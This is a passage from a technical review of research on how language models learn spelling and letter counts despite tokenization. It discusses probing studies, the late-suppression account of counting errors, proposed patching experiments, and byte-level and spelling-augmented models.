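| Merge the pair with priority | ·a bc d | ·a b cd |
| Apply the next merge that fits | ·a bcd | ·ab cd |

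The letters b and c are split only in the right-hand column, where merging them has low priority. If b and c merge early, tokens that end in b will seldom come directly before a token that starts with c, whatever their other letters are. A model predicts the next token better if it treats these tokens alike in this respect, and they share only their last letter. It can therefore learn about the letters in its tokens without being given the spelling. Sato and Sasano checked the premise on scrambled text and found that letter pairs with low merge priority did appear more often across token boundaries.

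Ordinary merge priorities come from the training text, so Sato and Sasano ran a cleaner test with a tokenizer designed by hand, shuffling the order of its merges. Its vocabulary consists of every string of one to three lower-case letters, with and without a leading space, which makes 2 × (26 + 26² + 26³) = 36,556 tokens. On scrambled text, the probes reached 62.4% accuracy. When they replaced every token in the training text with a random one of the same length, keeping the leading spaces, accuracy fell to 50.1%. This step changed only which tokens appeared next to each other, so the information about letters must have come from the neighbouring tokens.

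The result depends heavily on the letter's position. For tokens with a leading space, the probes were right 90.6% of the time about a letter in third position, 54.4% in second and 49.8% in first, which is chance. The third letter borders on the next token and so affects where the split falls. The first letter's first merge is always with the space, so it has no influence on the split. Yet Hiraoka and Inui also used tokens with a leading space, and in their models the first letter was the easiest to read. Merge rules of this kind can't explain that, so real models probably learn first letters from other cues.

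### Spelling habits, grammar and meaning

Natural text has its own regularities. For instance, English words rarely begin with "ck", and these letters tend to follow a short vowel, so the end of one fragment limits how the next can start. To measure this effect, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary text into three-letter blocks without merge rules, which turns "enterprise" into "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probes scored 80.3% on blocks from inside words and 50.1% on blocks that start a word, which have no earlier letters to constrain them.

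With byte-pair encoding, tokens of up to three letters at the start of a word scored 75.3% instead of 50.1%. Sato and Sasano attribute this 25-point difference to merge rules. Merge rules probably don't explain all of it, because the two tokenizers produce different tokens. A short byte-pair token is more likely to be a whole word, whose meaning and grammatical role provide further clues.

Tokenization also makes spelling useful for a model to learn, because one word can appear as many different token sequences. In GPT-style tokenizers, "dictionary" after a space is one token, but its plural becomes " diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this has over 200 tokenizations in a large text collection, counting its variants and misspellings. A model could learn separately that each of these stands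 for the same word, but if it learns the letters in each token, it can recognize all of them, including new ones.

They tested this on simple word vectors instead of a full language model. Splitting 5% of words in a random alternative way raised the probes' F1 score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting 50% this way lowered it to 62.3. They suggest that too much variety in a small collection leaves too few examples of each token. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to language models in *StochasTok* and found that varying the tokenization during training helps the models capture spelling.

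The model with whole words as tokens had none of these aids, but its embeddings still gave 61.2% accuracy on ordinary text. Some of this spelling information probably comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, compared with 85% of adverbs, so a model that has learned to treat "quickly" as an adverb has also learned something about its letters. When Sato and Sasano removed grammatical endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text, accuracy fell to 58.2%, and to 57.3% when they also removed endings such as "-ly" and "-tion". The real losses may be larger, because the paper describes the models in this experiment both as having whole-word tokens and as having a byte-pair tokenizer. If they used byte-pair encoding, the losses should be measured from 66.7% instead of 61.2%.

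Another possible source is the link between sound and meaning. Some words that start alike have related meanings, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", or "grab", "grasp" and "grip". If such words have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned that "slip" contains an l can guess that "slide" does too. Sato and Sasano tested this by splitting the data so that words with the same letter pair never appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the pair was the probed letter and the one before it, and to 57.8% when it was the probed letter and the one after it. But this split also limits what the probe can learn from shared endings, as in "walked" and "played", so part of the drop may be due to grammar again.

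Sato and Sasano also could not rule out that the model learned some spellings directly, from word lists or spelling rules in the web text. Their experiments show that several indirect cues help a small model trained on English learn spellings. GPT-J's 84.0% is much higher than the 66.7% they set out to explain, and larger models may get the additional knowledge from other cues.

### When character skills appear in training

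Information about letters builds up gradually during training. In Sato and Sasano's nanoGPT model, the probes' accuracy rose from 61.4% at the first saved stage of training to 66.7% at the last. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different pattern for tasks that require a model to use the letters.

They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random strings, all 4, 6 or 8 characters long, and trained small models on 19 editing tasks at once. Seven tasks involve only whole words, such as reversing the order of the words in a sentence. The other twelve involve characters, such as deleting a given letter everywhere or writing the sentence backwards. If an edit breaks up a word, the result is written in single-character tokens, and the model has to work out from many such results which letters each word contains. The strings are random and occur in random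 order, so grammar, meaning and merge rules provide no cues.

The models learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks they stayed near zero for a long time and then improved abruptly, and this happened later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. Cosma and colleagues explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added at random. Here the tokens and the characters are the nodes, and each association that the model learns is a link. At first the links form small separate clusters. Past a critical number they join into one large cluster, and the model begins to generalise. If V is the size of the vocabulary and K the number of characters per token, the number of training steps before this happens should be proportional to

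√(V × K).

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the skill by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Their figures for 4-character tokens agree well with this. When the vocabulary grew from 8,192 to 16,384 strings, the starting point moved from 180,000 to 260,000 steps in a model with 45 million parameters (a factor of 1.44) and from 81,000 to 110,000 steps in one with 150 million (a factor of 1.36). A model with 10 million parameters didn't acquire the skill within 750,000 steps at either vocabulary size.

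The scoring makes the improvement look more sudden than the underlying learning, because an answer counts only if every character is right. Writing 16 four-letter words backwards takes 64 correct letters. If the model gets each letter right independently 90% of the time, it gets about 0.1% of the sentences entirely right, but at 99% it gets 53% right. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that, in earlier work on percolation, less strict measures changed trend at the same point.

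They also trained their model on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and without extra help it never learned the character tasks. They expect larger vocabularies to make the tasks harder to learn. In Hiraoka and Inui's tests, however, LLaMA3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, spelled nearly all the tokens tested, while Amber, which has the smallest vocabulary of the four models at 32,000, spelled worst. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't refute the effect of vocabulary size, but it shows that other factors can outweigh it and that a large model can learn to spell despite a large vocabulary.

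### Presence, position and use

A model can encode which letters a token contains without encoding their positions, and it can encode both without being able to use them in a task. Most of the probes above test only whether a letter is present, which isn't enough even for counting, because a letter can appear more than once in a token.

A letter's position in a token is harder to read from the embedding. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained probes on the embeddings of LLaMA2-7B to identify the letter at a given position. The probes were right 51.4% of the time when counting from the front and 41.9% when counting from the back. Probes on the same embeddings were 99.9% accurate at telling whether one token's text contains another's, but that figure exaggerates the contrast. The test covered all possible pairs of strings,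 almost none of which match, so a probe could score very high mainly by answering no. Weak knowledge of position would help explain why Uzan and Pinter found more indexing errors when the letter was inside a long token.

A model that knows the letters in a token may still be unable to use them. *CUTE* (2024), a set of test questions, has tasks on both characters and whole words, which helps to distinguish models that don't understand an instruction from models that don't know which characters their tokens contain. According to Sato and Sasano's summary, models were fairly reliable at identifying what a string contains but did poorly at inserting or reordering letters.

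When MW and JB asked GPT-J whether particular words contained particular letters, such as a g in "peace", it tended to answer yes to every question. Yet it could often spell the same words correctly. They suggest that spelling is easier because the model runs once for each letter and can build on the letters it has already written, whereas it must answer yes or no in a single run. A single run was enough for GPT-J to name a token's first letter correctly about 96.7% of the time.

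## Why can a model hold the right letter count and still answer wrongly?

Counting a letter in a single run is harder than naming a word's first letter, because the model has to combine information from every token and have the total ready at the answer position. Small models scored close to chance on this task in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where Datta, Marreddy and colleagues also probed the networks for the correct count. The probes could read it in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. The researchers concluded that models compute the count early and then suppress it in their last layers. The claim that models compute the count depends on what a successful probe proves, and the claim that they suppress it depends on how the researchers measured suppression.

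### The case for suppression

Datta and colleagues used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. They ran Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters once per prompt and took the highest-scoring next token as the answer. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to act as an assistant, changed the models' stock answers, such as "1", more than it changed their accuracy. Most of the tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

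These stock answers probably explain which questions the models got wrong most often. The Qwen and Gemma models did worse on vowels, on words with many tokens, and on letters that occur at both the start and the end of a word. A model that always answers "1" gets every question of the last kind wrong, because the letter occurs at least twice. Vowels also tend to repeat more often, as do letters in long words. The lower accuracy on words with many tokens is therefore poor evidence that tokenization makes counting harder.

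The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict the letter's count, then tested it on words outside its training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. Accuracy stayed above 80% at the word's last token, where the model could have combined the counts of all the word's tokens, but was below 80% at the answer position. In the other models, probes at the word's last token also exceeded 80% in most layers. Answering "1" every time is right for only a third of these questions, so the probes recovered far more information about the counts than the models' answers showed.

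To find the point where the right answer loses out, Datta and colleagues needed finer measures than right or wrong. A model's output matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that row with the final vector is the token's score, or logit, written L here, and the scores determine the probabilities P. The two measures are

Δ = L(correct answer) − average L of the two most probable wrong answers

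Δₚ = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

The logit difference Δ measures the model's preference for the right answer as that answer's score minus the average score of its rivals. The probability gap Δₚ is the difference in probability between the answer the model chose and the right one. Suppose the right answer is 2 and the scores for "1", "2" and "3" are 4, 3.5 and 1. Then Δ is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities are about 60%, 37% and 3%, so Δₚ is about 24 percentage points. The model answers "1" because it has the highest score, but Δ is still positive because the low score for "3" pulls the rivals' average below the score for "2".

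Both measures normally describe the network's final output. The logit lens extends them to earlier points by applying the output matrix to the residual stream there, as though the network had stopped. The change in Δₚ across a component then indicates how that component shifted the balance between the two answers.

Datta and colleagues applied the lens to about 100 questions that each model had answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the MLP of the second-to-last layer, 9 at the attention heads of the last layer and 8 at its MLP. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening occurred at the last layer's MLP (about 7.5 points), with only 0.2 points at its attention heads. The researchers call these parts "negative components" and argue that they override a correct count in favour of a stock answer.

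### Lowering one answer or raising another

The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers, Δₚ, can widen even when the right answer becomes more likely. If a layer raises "1" from 10% to 50% and the correct "2" from 8% to 30%, Δₚ grows from 2 to 20 points although the right answer's probability has almost quadrupled. Datta and colleagues use the gap as a stand-in for suppression because it reflects both a rise in the wrong answer's probability and a fall in the right answer's, but an account of suppression has to separate the two.

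Their figures suggest that the gap widened mainly because the stock answer became more probable. They report that the final layer increased its probability by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA3.2-3B. If these are percentage points from the same questions, Qwen's stock answer gained 30 while the gap widened by only 9 + 8 = 17, so the right answer must have gained about 13. In the Llama model, the stock answer gained 7 and the gap widened by 7.7, which would leave the right answer almost unchanged. The paper doesn't explain how the two sets of figures relate, so this calculation may not hold.

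The gap was also bound to widen somewhere because the models had answered all of these questions wrongly. A model's chosen answer always has a higher probability than the correct one, so the gap had to end above zero. It probably starts near zero, because the lens shows hardly any preference for numbers in early layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, applied the lens to five small models, including Qwen2.5-3B, and found that a number first became the top prediction between 75% and 87.5% of the way through the layers. The informative part of the result is therefore which late components widen the gap. A comparison with correctly answered questions would help, since a component that always promotes "1" should improve the answer whenever the count is 1.

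Activation patching provides some causal evidence. Datta and colleagues paired prompts that differ in the word or the letter, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". They patched one component's output at a time into the second run and calculated how much of the original preference returned:

restored share = (Δ after patching − Δ in the second run) / (Δ in the first run − Δ in the second run)

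A share of 1 means full recovery, and a negative share means the copied output made things worse. In Qwen2.5-3B, no attention layer restored more than a few percent, so the model seems to have no dedicated place where attention transfers letter counts. One attention head had a negative share of 10–15%, which the researchers connect to the suppression they saw in the final layer. But they label this head as part of layer 32, and Venkatesh says the model has 36 layers, so either the label or the connection is wrong. They also selected pairs partly by requiring a positive Δ in the first run, but a wrongly answered prompt can also have a positive Δ, as in the example above.

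*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows why such conjectures need a direct test. The researchers, studying an unrelated task, had also suspected that late MLPs suppressed the correct answer. When they patched the MLPs one layer at a time, they found that the MLPs mostly reinforced a decision the attention heads had already made.

### What a successful probe proves

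The claim that the model computed the count in the first place rests on the probes. A letter count is an awkward thing to probe for, because it is the sum of the counts in a word's tokens. Suppose the embeddings e₁, e₂ and e₃ of "str", "aw" and "berry" each contain their own number of r's along a direction w. Attention heads mix vectors from earlier positions, so a later position may receive something close to the sum of all three. A probe that has learned w then gets

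w · (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) = w · e₁ + w · e₂ + w · e₃ = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The probe's answer is correct, but the researcher found the direction w by training on the correct counts. The network may never have learned to treat w as a count or use it to choose an answer.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured how much of a prompt remains readable near the answer. He wrote ten versions of each arithmetic question that differed only in the last digit of one number. By comparing the versions, a probe could identify the digit from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In the language model Ouro-1.4B, the probe was right 92–97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified a colour word in an irrelevant added sentence 99–100% of the time. When a probe can read almost any input at that position, it may also be able to read a value that depends on those inputs,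 even if the model has not computed it.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified the same digits only 12–27% of the time across four models, even though the comparison had shown the information was there. The lower accuracy that Datta and colleagues found at the answer position may therefore mean that the count is harder to read there, rather than that the model had lost it by then.

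One of Shalev Merin's tests checks whether a probe does better on the model's vectors than it could on separate copies of the inputs. This works for a value such as the remainder of a + b after division by 5, which a linear probe can't generally get by adding one contribution from a and one from b. The test can't show whether the model computed a letter count, because a letter count is a sum of contributions from each input, and the probe could add those itself.

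A model may compute a value and yet not use it at the position where a probe finds it. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country but never writes it. Replacing the directions for the country at the city's name with those for another country usually changed the answer to the other country's capital. At the last token of the prompt, probes identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire vector there didn't change the answer to the new country's capital.

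There is also evidence that some probes find results the model has computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct first digit of a sum even when the model gave a wrong one. They did this accurately only in deeper layers, whereas the numbers to be added were readable as early as layer 5. If the probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. The letter-count probes on single tokens in Qwen2.5-3B showed no such delay. They were most accurate near the start of the network, as expected if they were reading spelling from the embeddings.

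Controls can rule out some simpler explanations for a probe's success. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes could read certain remainders perfectly from a number's raw digits and from an untrained network, so success on a trained network was not evidence that it had learned them. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, arguing that their probes couldn't have memorised the answers because the training and test words were different. But different words can share tokens, and a probe that has learned the count for "berry" from one word can apply it to another. A probe can also use a general cue such as length, even when the training and test words differ.

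### Probing a word when no one has asked about it

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues compared probes on words that appeared with and without a task. They tested 16 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks about words of three to nine letters. They ran the same kind of probe on a question, such as one asking for the last letter of "cat", and on the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' These models can't use later text when they process a token, so when they reach "cat" in that sentence, nothing has indicated a task. Any letter information a probe finds at that point therefore comes with the word. In the prompts that Datta and colleagues used, the letter came before the word, so their probes on the word can't show whether the information comes with the word or is computed for the task.

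Acharya and colleagues also calculated a word-only floor, the best score that simple predictors can reach without seeing the model's vectors. These predictors use the word's length, the set of letters it contains (ignoring order and repeats), and the letter in the question if there is one. The researchers left out any predictor that would give away the answer, such as length when the task is to give the length. Only accuracy above this floor counts as information from the model.

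The table gives averages over the 16 models for prompts without worked examples. The floor is in percent and the other columns are percentage points above it:

| Property | Word-only floor | Word's own tokens | Answer position, no question | Answer position, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7 | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7 | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2 | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
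| Word length | 36.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

In every model, the word's own tokens carried information about the three letter properties. This supports the first part of the suppression account, that models have information about letters before they answer. The amount of information didn't grow reliably with model size.

The question added a second signal at the answer position. For the last letter, the most frequent letter, the letter at a given position and the length of the word, this signal was larger in larger models, but only in the upper half of the network. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the answer position contained less information about the last letter than the word's own tokens did (25.7 points above the floor against 30.7). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it contained more (43.4 against 34.4).

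Word length is the clearest evidence that models assemble some information about a word when the prompt asks for it. Probes recovered almost no information about length from the word's tokens beyond the baseline, but they recovered a good deal at the answer position once the prompt asked for it. This signal is often specific to the question. For the last letter, about 70% of the increase in signal disappeared when the prompt asked about a different property of the same word.

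Acharya and colleagues don't claim that this late signal is a computation. The model might be combining information from several tokens, or putting existing information into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also raises the possibility that probes near the answer read the model's probabilities for the candidate answers instead of a stored concept. In that case, the "hidden" count would be part of the output process.

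### Letter counts without the shortcuts

On the original letter-counting task, probes beat the word-only floor in only 2 of the 16 models because of how the words were chosen. Acharya and colleagues had made the different counts about equally common, and a word with three of the same letter has to be fairly long. Word length alone therefore predicted 43.9% of the answers, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common count.

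Making every count equally common at each word length still left two other shortcuts. About half of the questions with the answer 3 were about the letter e, so the letter in the question was a clue. The number of repeated letters in the word was a better clue and predicted 59% of the answers, because the answer is always 1 for a word without repeats.

The final version removed these clues as well. All its words have exactly two more letters than they have different letters, and the same letters appear in questions with each answer. For example, "address", "letters" and "between" each have seven letters, five of them different, but e occurs once, twice and three times. On this version, probes beat the floor of 40.4% in 14 models with three worked examples in the prompt and in all 16 with none. The best result was about 66%, 25.9 points above the floor.

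The models' vectors therefore contain some information about counts beyond these surface clues. But about half of it was present at the answer position even without a question, and the part that the question added did not grow significantly with model size. Larger models show a stronger late signal on some other tasks, but not on counting a given letter.

The same problem with length probably inflates the results in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which trained its probes on 1,000 words for each count. Their accuracy also averages over letters of very different difficulty. A probe for e may have to distinguish several counts, while a rare letter such as q may have enough words only for counts of 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. The 66% and the 80% aren't directly comparable, because Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter on thousands of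 words, whereas Acharya and colleagues trained one probe for all letters on part of a set of 792 questions.

The gap in accuracy between probes and the models' own answers was also much smaller without the shortcuts. With three worked examples in the prompt, probes were about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models on the two redesigned counting tasks, regardless of model size. In the earlier study, the gap was more than 40 points. Some of the remaining gap may exist because probes are trained on hundreds of labelled words, while the models get only three examples.

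### Default answers and misread counts

A model can give the same wrong answer every time even though its output scores contain the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two possible answers, A and B. The score for A is always 0, while the score for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, but anyone who sees both scores can tell which answer is correct. The model errs because its fixed preference for A outweighs the evidence, not because something has suppressed the information.

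A model that always answers "1" might have the same problem. To check, researchers could train one classifier on the model's scores for "1", "2" and "3", and another on its final vector. If both predict the count equally well, the information has reached the scores, and the fault lies in the model's preference for "1". If the classifier trained on the vector does reliably better, some of the information is lost when the model turns the vector into scores.

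Evidence that models give default answers comes from a related task in which the items to be counted are visible. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models how many items a list contained. Qwen models often turned an odd number into a nearby even one, while Llama tended to count too low. When the models were wrong, probes could still read the right number 85–96% of the time. Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which made the same kind of error.

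In one test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right. These results fit better with an MLP that pushes the model towards certain numbers, which helps when one of them is right, than with one that only suppresses correct counts. An MLP that only did that wouldn't be needed for so many correct answers. Venkatesh likewise found that switching off the late MLP that introduces the wrong count of repeated words in Llama-3.2-1B never restored the right one.

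In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes instead that the final vector contains the count in a direction that the output matrix doesn't use. When Qwen3-8B could answer only with a digit from 1 to 9, it counted letters correctly 49.3% of the time. After Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the output matrix for these digits, accuracy rose to 98.0%.

The nine trainable rows applied to the final vector are a linear classifier with nine classes, or a probe, so training them is not really a repair. The result shows that a trained classifier can get the count from the final vector, but it leaves open whether the original model had computed a count. It is evidence against one version of the suppression account, in which the last layers erase the information, because in this model the count was still readable after those layers.

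With the retrained rows, the model also failed when it could write freely, scoring 0% on a task that involved counting things mentioned in a passage. Garcia attributes this to poor routing, meaning that attention heads don't deliver the count in a usable form. Training small additions to the attention weights raised free-form accuracy on letter counting to 51.2%. On the passage task, however, training additions to the MLPs worked better (96.0%) than training the attention weights (63.5%). Improvement after training attention is therefore weak evidence that attention caused the original failure.

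### An experiment to separate the explanations

There is strong evidence that models store which letters a word contains, but much weaker evidence that they have a usable count of them. The suppression account is based only on models of at most 9 billion parameters that had to answer in a single run, without spelling the word first. It doesn't explain errors in models that write out their reasoning, and nobody has shown that it applies to the strongest current models.

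Swapping counts between two runs could decide between the explanations, but letter counting lacks causal evidence of this kind. The experiment could follow *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which moved vectors at the answer position between prompts with different counts and measured how often the output matched the source prompt's count. Gurnee and colleagues have comparable causal evidence for the line character count, since removing the directions that encode it does serious harm only where the next token is a newline.

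Take a model that answers "1" to nearly everything, and ask it for the number of e's in "address" and in "between". Just before the last two layers, replace the part of the "address" vector that encodes the count at the answer position with the corresponding part from "between". Then run the rest of the network twice. In one run, fix the output of the suspected late components at its average over many prompts with evenly balanced counts. In the other, remove their output altogether. Averaging keeps any constant push towards "1" but eliminates whatever depends on the particular count, while removal eliminates both. The explanations predict different answers:

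| Explanation | Late output fixed at its average | Late output removed |
|---|---|---|
| The last layers suppress whichever count is right | 3 | 3 |
| The last layers always push towards "1" | 1 | 3 |
| No usable count reaches the answer position | 1 | No reliable change to 3 |

A real model may combine these faults, and removing a component can disturb the network in other ways. The swap must also transfer the count without transferring the letters of "between". Shalev Merin's method partly guards against this by excluding the directions that carry copies of the inputs and comparing the result with a swap along random directions.

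If the outcome matches the last row, a further test could distinguish poor routing from a missing count. Researchers would take the count information that probes find at the word's last token, translate it into the form that a model uses at the answer position when it counts correctly, and insert it there. A right answer would suggest that poor routing caused the error, provided that the translation did not compute the count itself. The original swap would also have to work on questions that the model already answers correctly. Otherwise, an unchanged answer might only mean that the researchers had moved the wrong directions.

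## Do the errors disappear when tokens hide nothing?

If hidden letters cause the errors, a model that receives the letters should stop making them, and any errors that remain must have another cause. CharBench's correlations couldn't show whether hidden letters are the cause. Some researchers have since replaced tokens with bytes, while others have kept the tokenizer and added spelling to the embeddings. In a third kind of experiment, models count whole words, so spelling doesn't matter.

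### Converting a finished model to bytes

A byte-level model has a vocabulary of 256 byte values plus a few special symbols. It receives "strawberry" as ten bytes instead of three tokens. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. English text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, and the network has to process every position, so training a competitive byte model from scratch is expensive.

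Byteification avoids most of this training by converting an already trained model. In October 2026, researchers from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three other universities published such a method in *Nature*. According to an LMU Munich news release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes less than 1% of the training such a model normally needs and largely preserves the original's performance.

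The method keeps the model's backbone, the large stack of layers between input and output, which takes the most compute. Ai2 applied the method to its open Olmo 3 models and named the result Bolmo. A small network in front of the backbone reads the bytes and pools each short run of them into one vector, called a patch. The backbone processes patches much as it used to process tokens, and another small network turns its output back into bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *One Byte, One Token* that training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 49 billion tokens in two stages.

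A patch still groups several letters, but the network computes its vector from those letters instead of looking it up in a table. Valentin Hofmann, the study's last author, told LMU Munich that the converted models are better at tasks such as spelling a word backwards. But a converted model has also had more training than its original, so training both kinds of model from scratch is a cleaner way to test whether patches cause the improvement.

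### Small models trained from scratch

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained such pairs at five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair read bytes, without patches, and the other read subword tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on a mixture of tasks that included exercises like those in CUTE, and tested them on CUTE itself.

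CUTE asks a model to spell words, join spelled-out letters, and insert, delete, swap or substitute characters. One question asks for an "l" after every "t" in "little", which gives "litltlle". Parallel questions apply the same operations to the words of a sentence. Wang and colleagues also used versions with random strings in place of real words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

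| Task | Subword 200M, real words | Subword 3B, real words | Subword 3B, random strings | Byte 3B, real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 51.7 | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Inserting characters | 17.3 | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Deleting characters | 24.1 | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Swapping characters | 4.0 | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Substituting characters | 17.2 | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |

Even the smallest byte model scored at least 99.2% on every character task with real words. A subword model with 15 times as many parameters scored far lower on the editing tasks.

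The subword models could clearly follow the instructions, since they scored above 94% on the same operations with whole words. They could also edit characters in random strings, which usually break into short tokens that hide fewer letters. They failed only when editing letters inside familiar words, which is strong evidence that hidden spelling was the cause.

Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. The byte models did about four times as much computation on the same text, and an extra method in the first 30% of training let them cover more text. Neither can explain why the subword models did so much better on random strings than on words. But the random strings may have been shorter than the words, since the published example, "bdj", has only three letters.

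Wang and colleagues also found that a byte model groups bytes into larger units on its own. When their 1-billion-parameter byte model copied phrases with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the original words. They then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages over about four bytes, without retraining the model, and performance on CUTE and other tests stayed close to normal. The model therefore doesn't need separate letters in every layer, which fits Ai2's decision to feed patches to the backbone.

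CUTE has no counting task, and all these models had been trained on exercises like the ones it contains. The scores show that visible letters make character editing easy to learn. They don't show how well a byte model edits without that training, or whether it can count.

### A large model without special practice

The conversion by Zhang and colleagues gives evidence on both points. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The original vocabulary already contained all 256 single bytes, so they kept those embeddings and deleted the longer tokens. They added no patches, and the backbone now takes one step per byte. They trained the whole model further, first on dictionaries and dialogues that the original model had written, and later mainly on Wikipedia text. This training took about 180 hours on eight processors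 and didn't target any benchmark.

The converted model matched the original within the margin of error on several tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and lost 4 to 6 points on some others. Its average on CUTE rose from 75.2% to 84.0% when both models answered without written-out reasoning:

| CUTE task | Original 27B | Byte 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding a character | 83.8 | 94.0 |
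| Inserting characters | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Deleting characters | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Swapping characters | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| Substituting characters | 37.2 | 71.2 |

The original model spelled every word correctly, so tokens no longer prevent a model of this size from spelling words out. It still got most insertions, swaps and substitutions wrong, where it has to produce the edited word without first writing out the letters. Giving it bytes improved its accuracy on all three kinds of edit, but the byte model still failed on more than three quarters of the swaps.

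Wang and colleagues' byte model, with a ninth of the parameters, got every swap right after practising similar exercises. Their subword model got 18% right with the same practice. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that reliable editing requires both visible letters and practice. Part of the gain at 27 billion parameters may come from the further training, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train the original model on the same material with its tokenizer intact.

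Counting and positioning remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested these in Chinese, with and without written-out reasoning. The scores are again in percent:

| Chinese task | Original | Byte | Original with reasoning | Byte with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 12.0 | 36.5 | 93 | 100 |
| Naming the character at a position | 23.0 | 24.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Finding a character's position | 22.0 | 35.0 | 95 | 100 |
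| Reversing text | 6.0 | 25.5 | 59 | 93 |

Bytes alone made the model better at counting, but it was still wrong almost two thirds of the time. They barely changed how well it named the character at a given position. Chinese is an unusual test because the original tokenizer hides less there than in English. On Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of its tokens are single characters. Bytes split each character into three units, so the byte model has to group them before it can count. Neither model received exactly one unit per character, but the original model came fairly close and still counted correctly only 12% of the time.

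The model also lost some of its knowledge about characters in the conversion. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5% at choosing the character with the same pronunciation, and from 63.0% to 47.0% at giving the number of strokes. It got 85 of the 200 pronunciation questions wrong, and in 71 of those it chose option A, apparently as a default. Writing out its reasoning raised its pronunciation score to 88%, still below the original model's 99%. On stroke counts it scored only 34% with reasoning, compared with the original's 69%.

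Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to how the original model stored these facts. A character with its own token also has its own embedding, and the model can attach a pronunciation and a stroke count to that embedding. The byte model has to relearn these facts for a sequence of three bytes, and reasoning can't supply a fact the model no longer has. Tokens can therefore hide what a unit is made of while making it easier to store facts about the whole unit.

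The byte model is also much slower. On the same processor, it wrote 24 English characters per second, while the original wrote 115. The slowdown is a reason to look for remedies that keep the tokenizer.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Spelling Bee Embeddings, the method that Rabe and colleagues tested on pairs of small models, leave the sequence of tokens unchanged. For each token t, the model averages its ordinary embedding with a vector built from its spelling:

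e(t) = ½ [e_token(t) + e_chars(t)]

e_chars(t) = (1/α) × [R₁(b₁) + R₂(b₂) + … + R₁₆(b₁₆)]

Here b₁ to b₁₆ are learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes. The method pads shorter tokens with null bytes and truncates longer ones. Rᵢ rotates a byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position i, and the constant α scales the spelling vector to about the same average size as the ordinary embedding.

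In "berry", the vector for r enters the sum twice, rotated for positions 3 and 4. Without the rotation, the sum would show which letters the token contains and how often, but "berry" and "byrre" would have the same spelling vector. The method adds only 256 byte vectors to the model and almost no computation.

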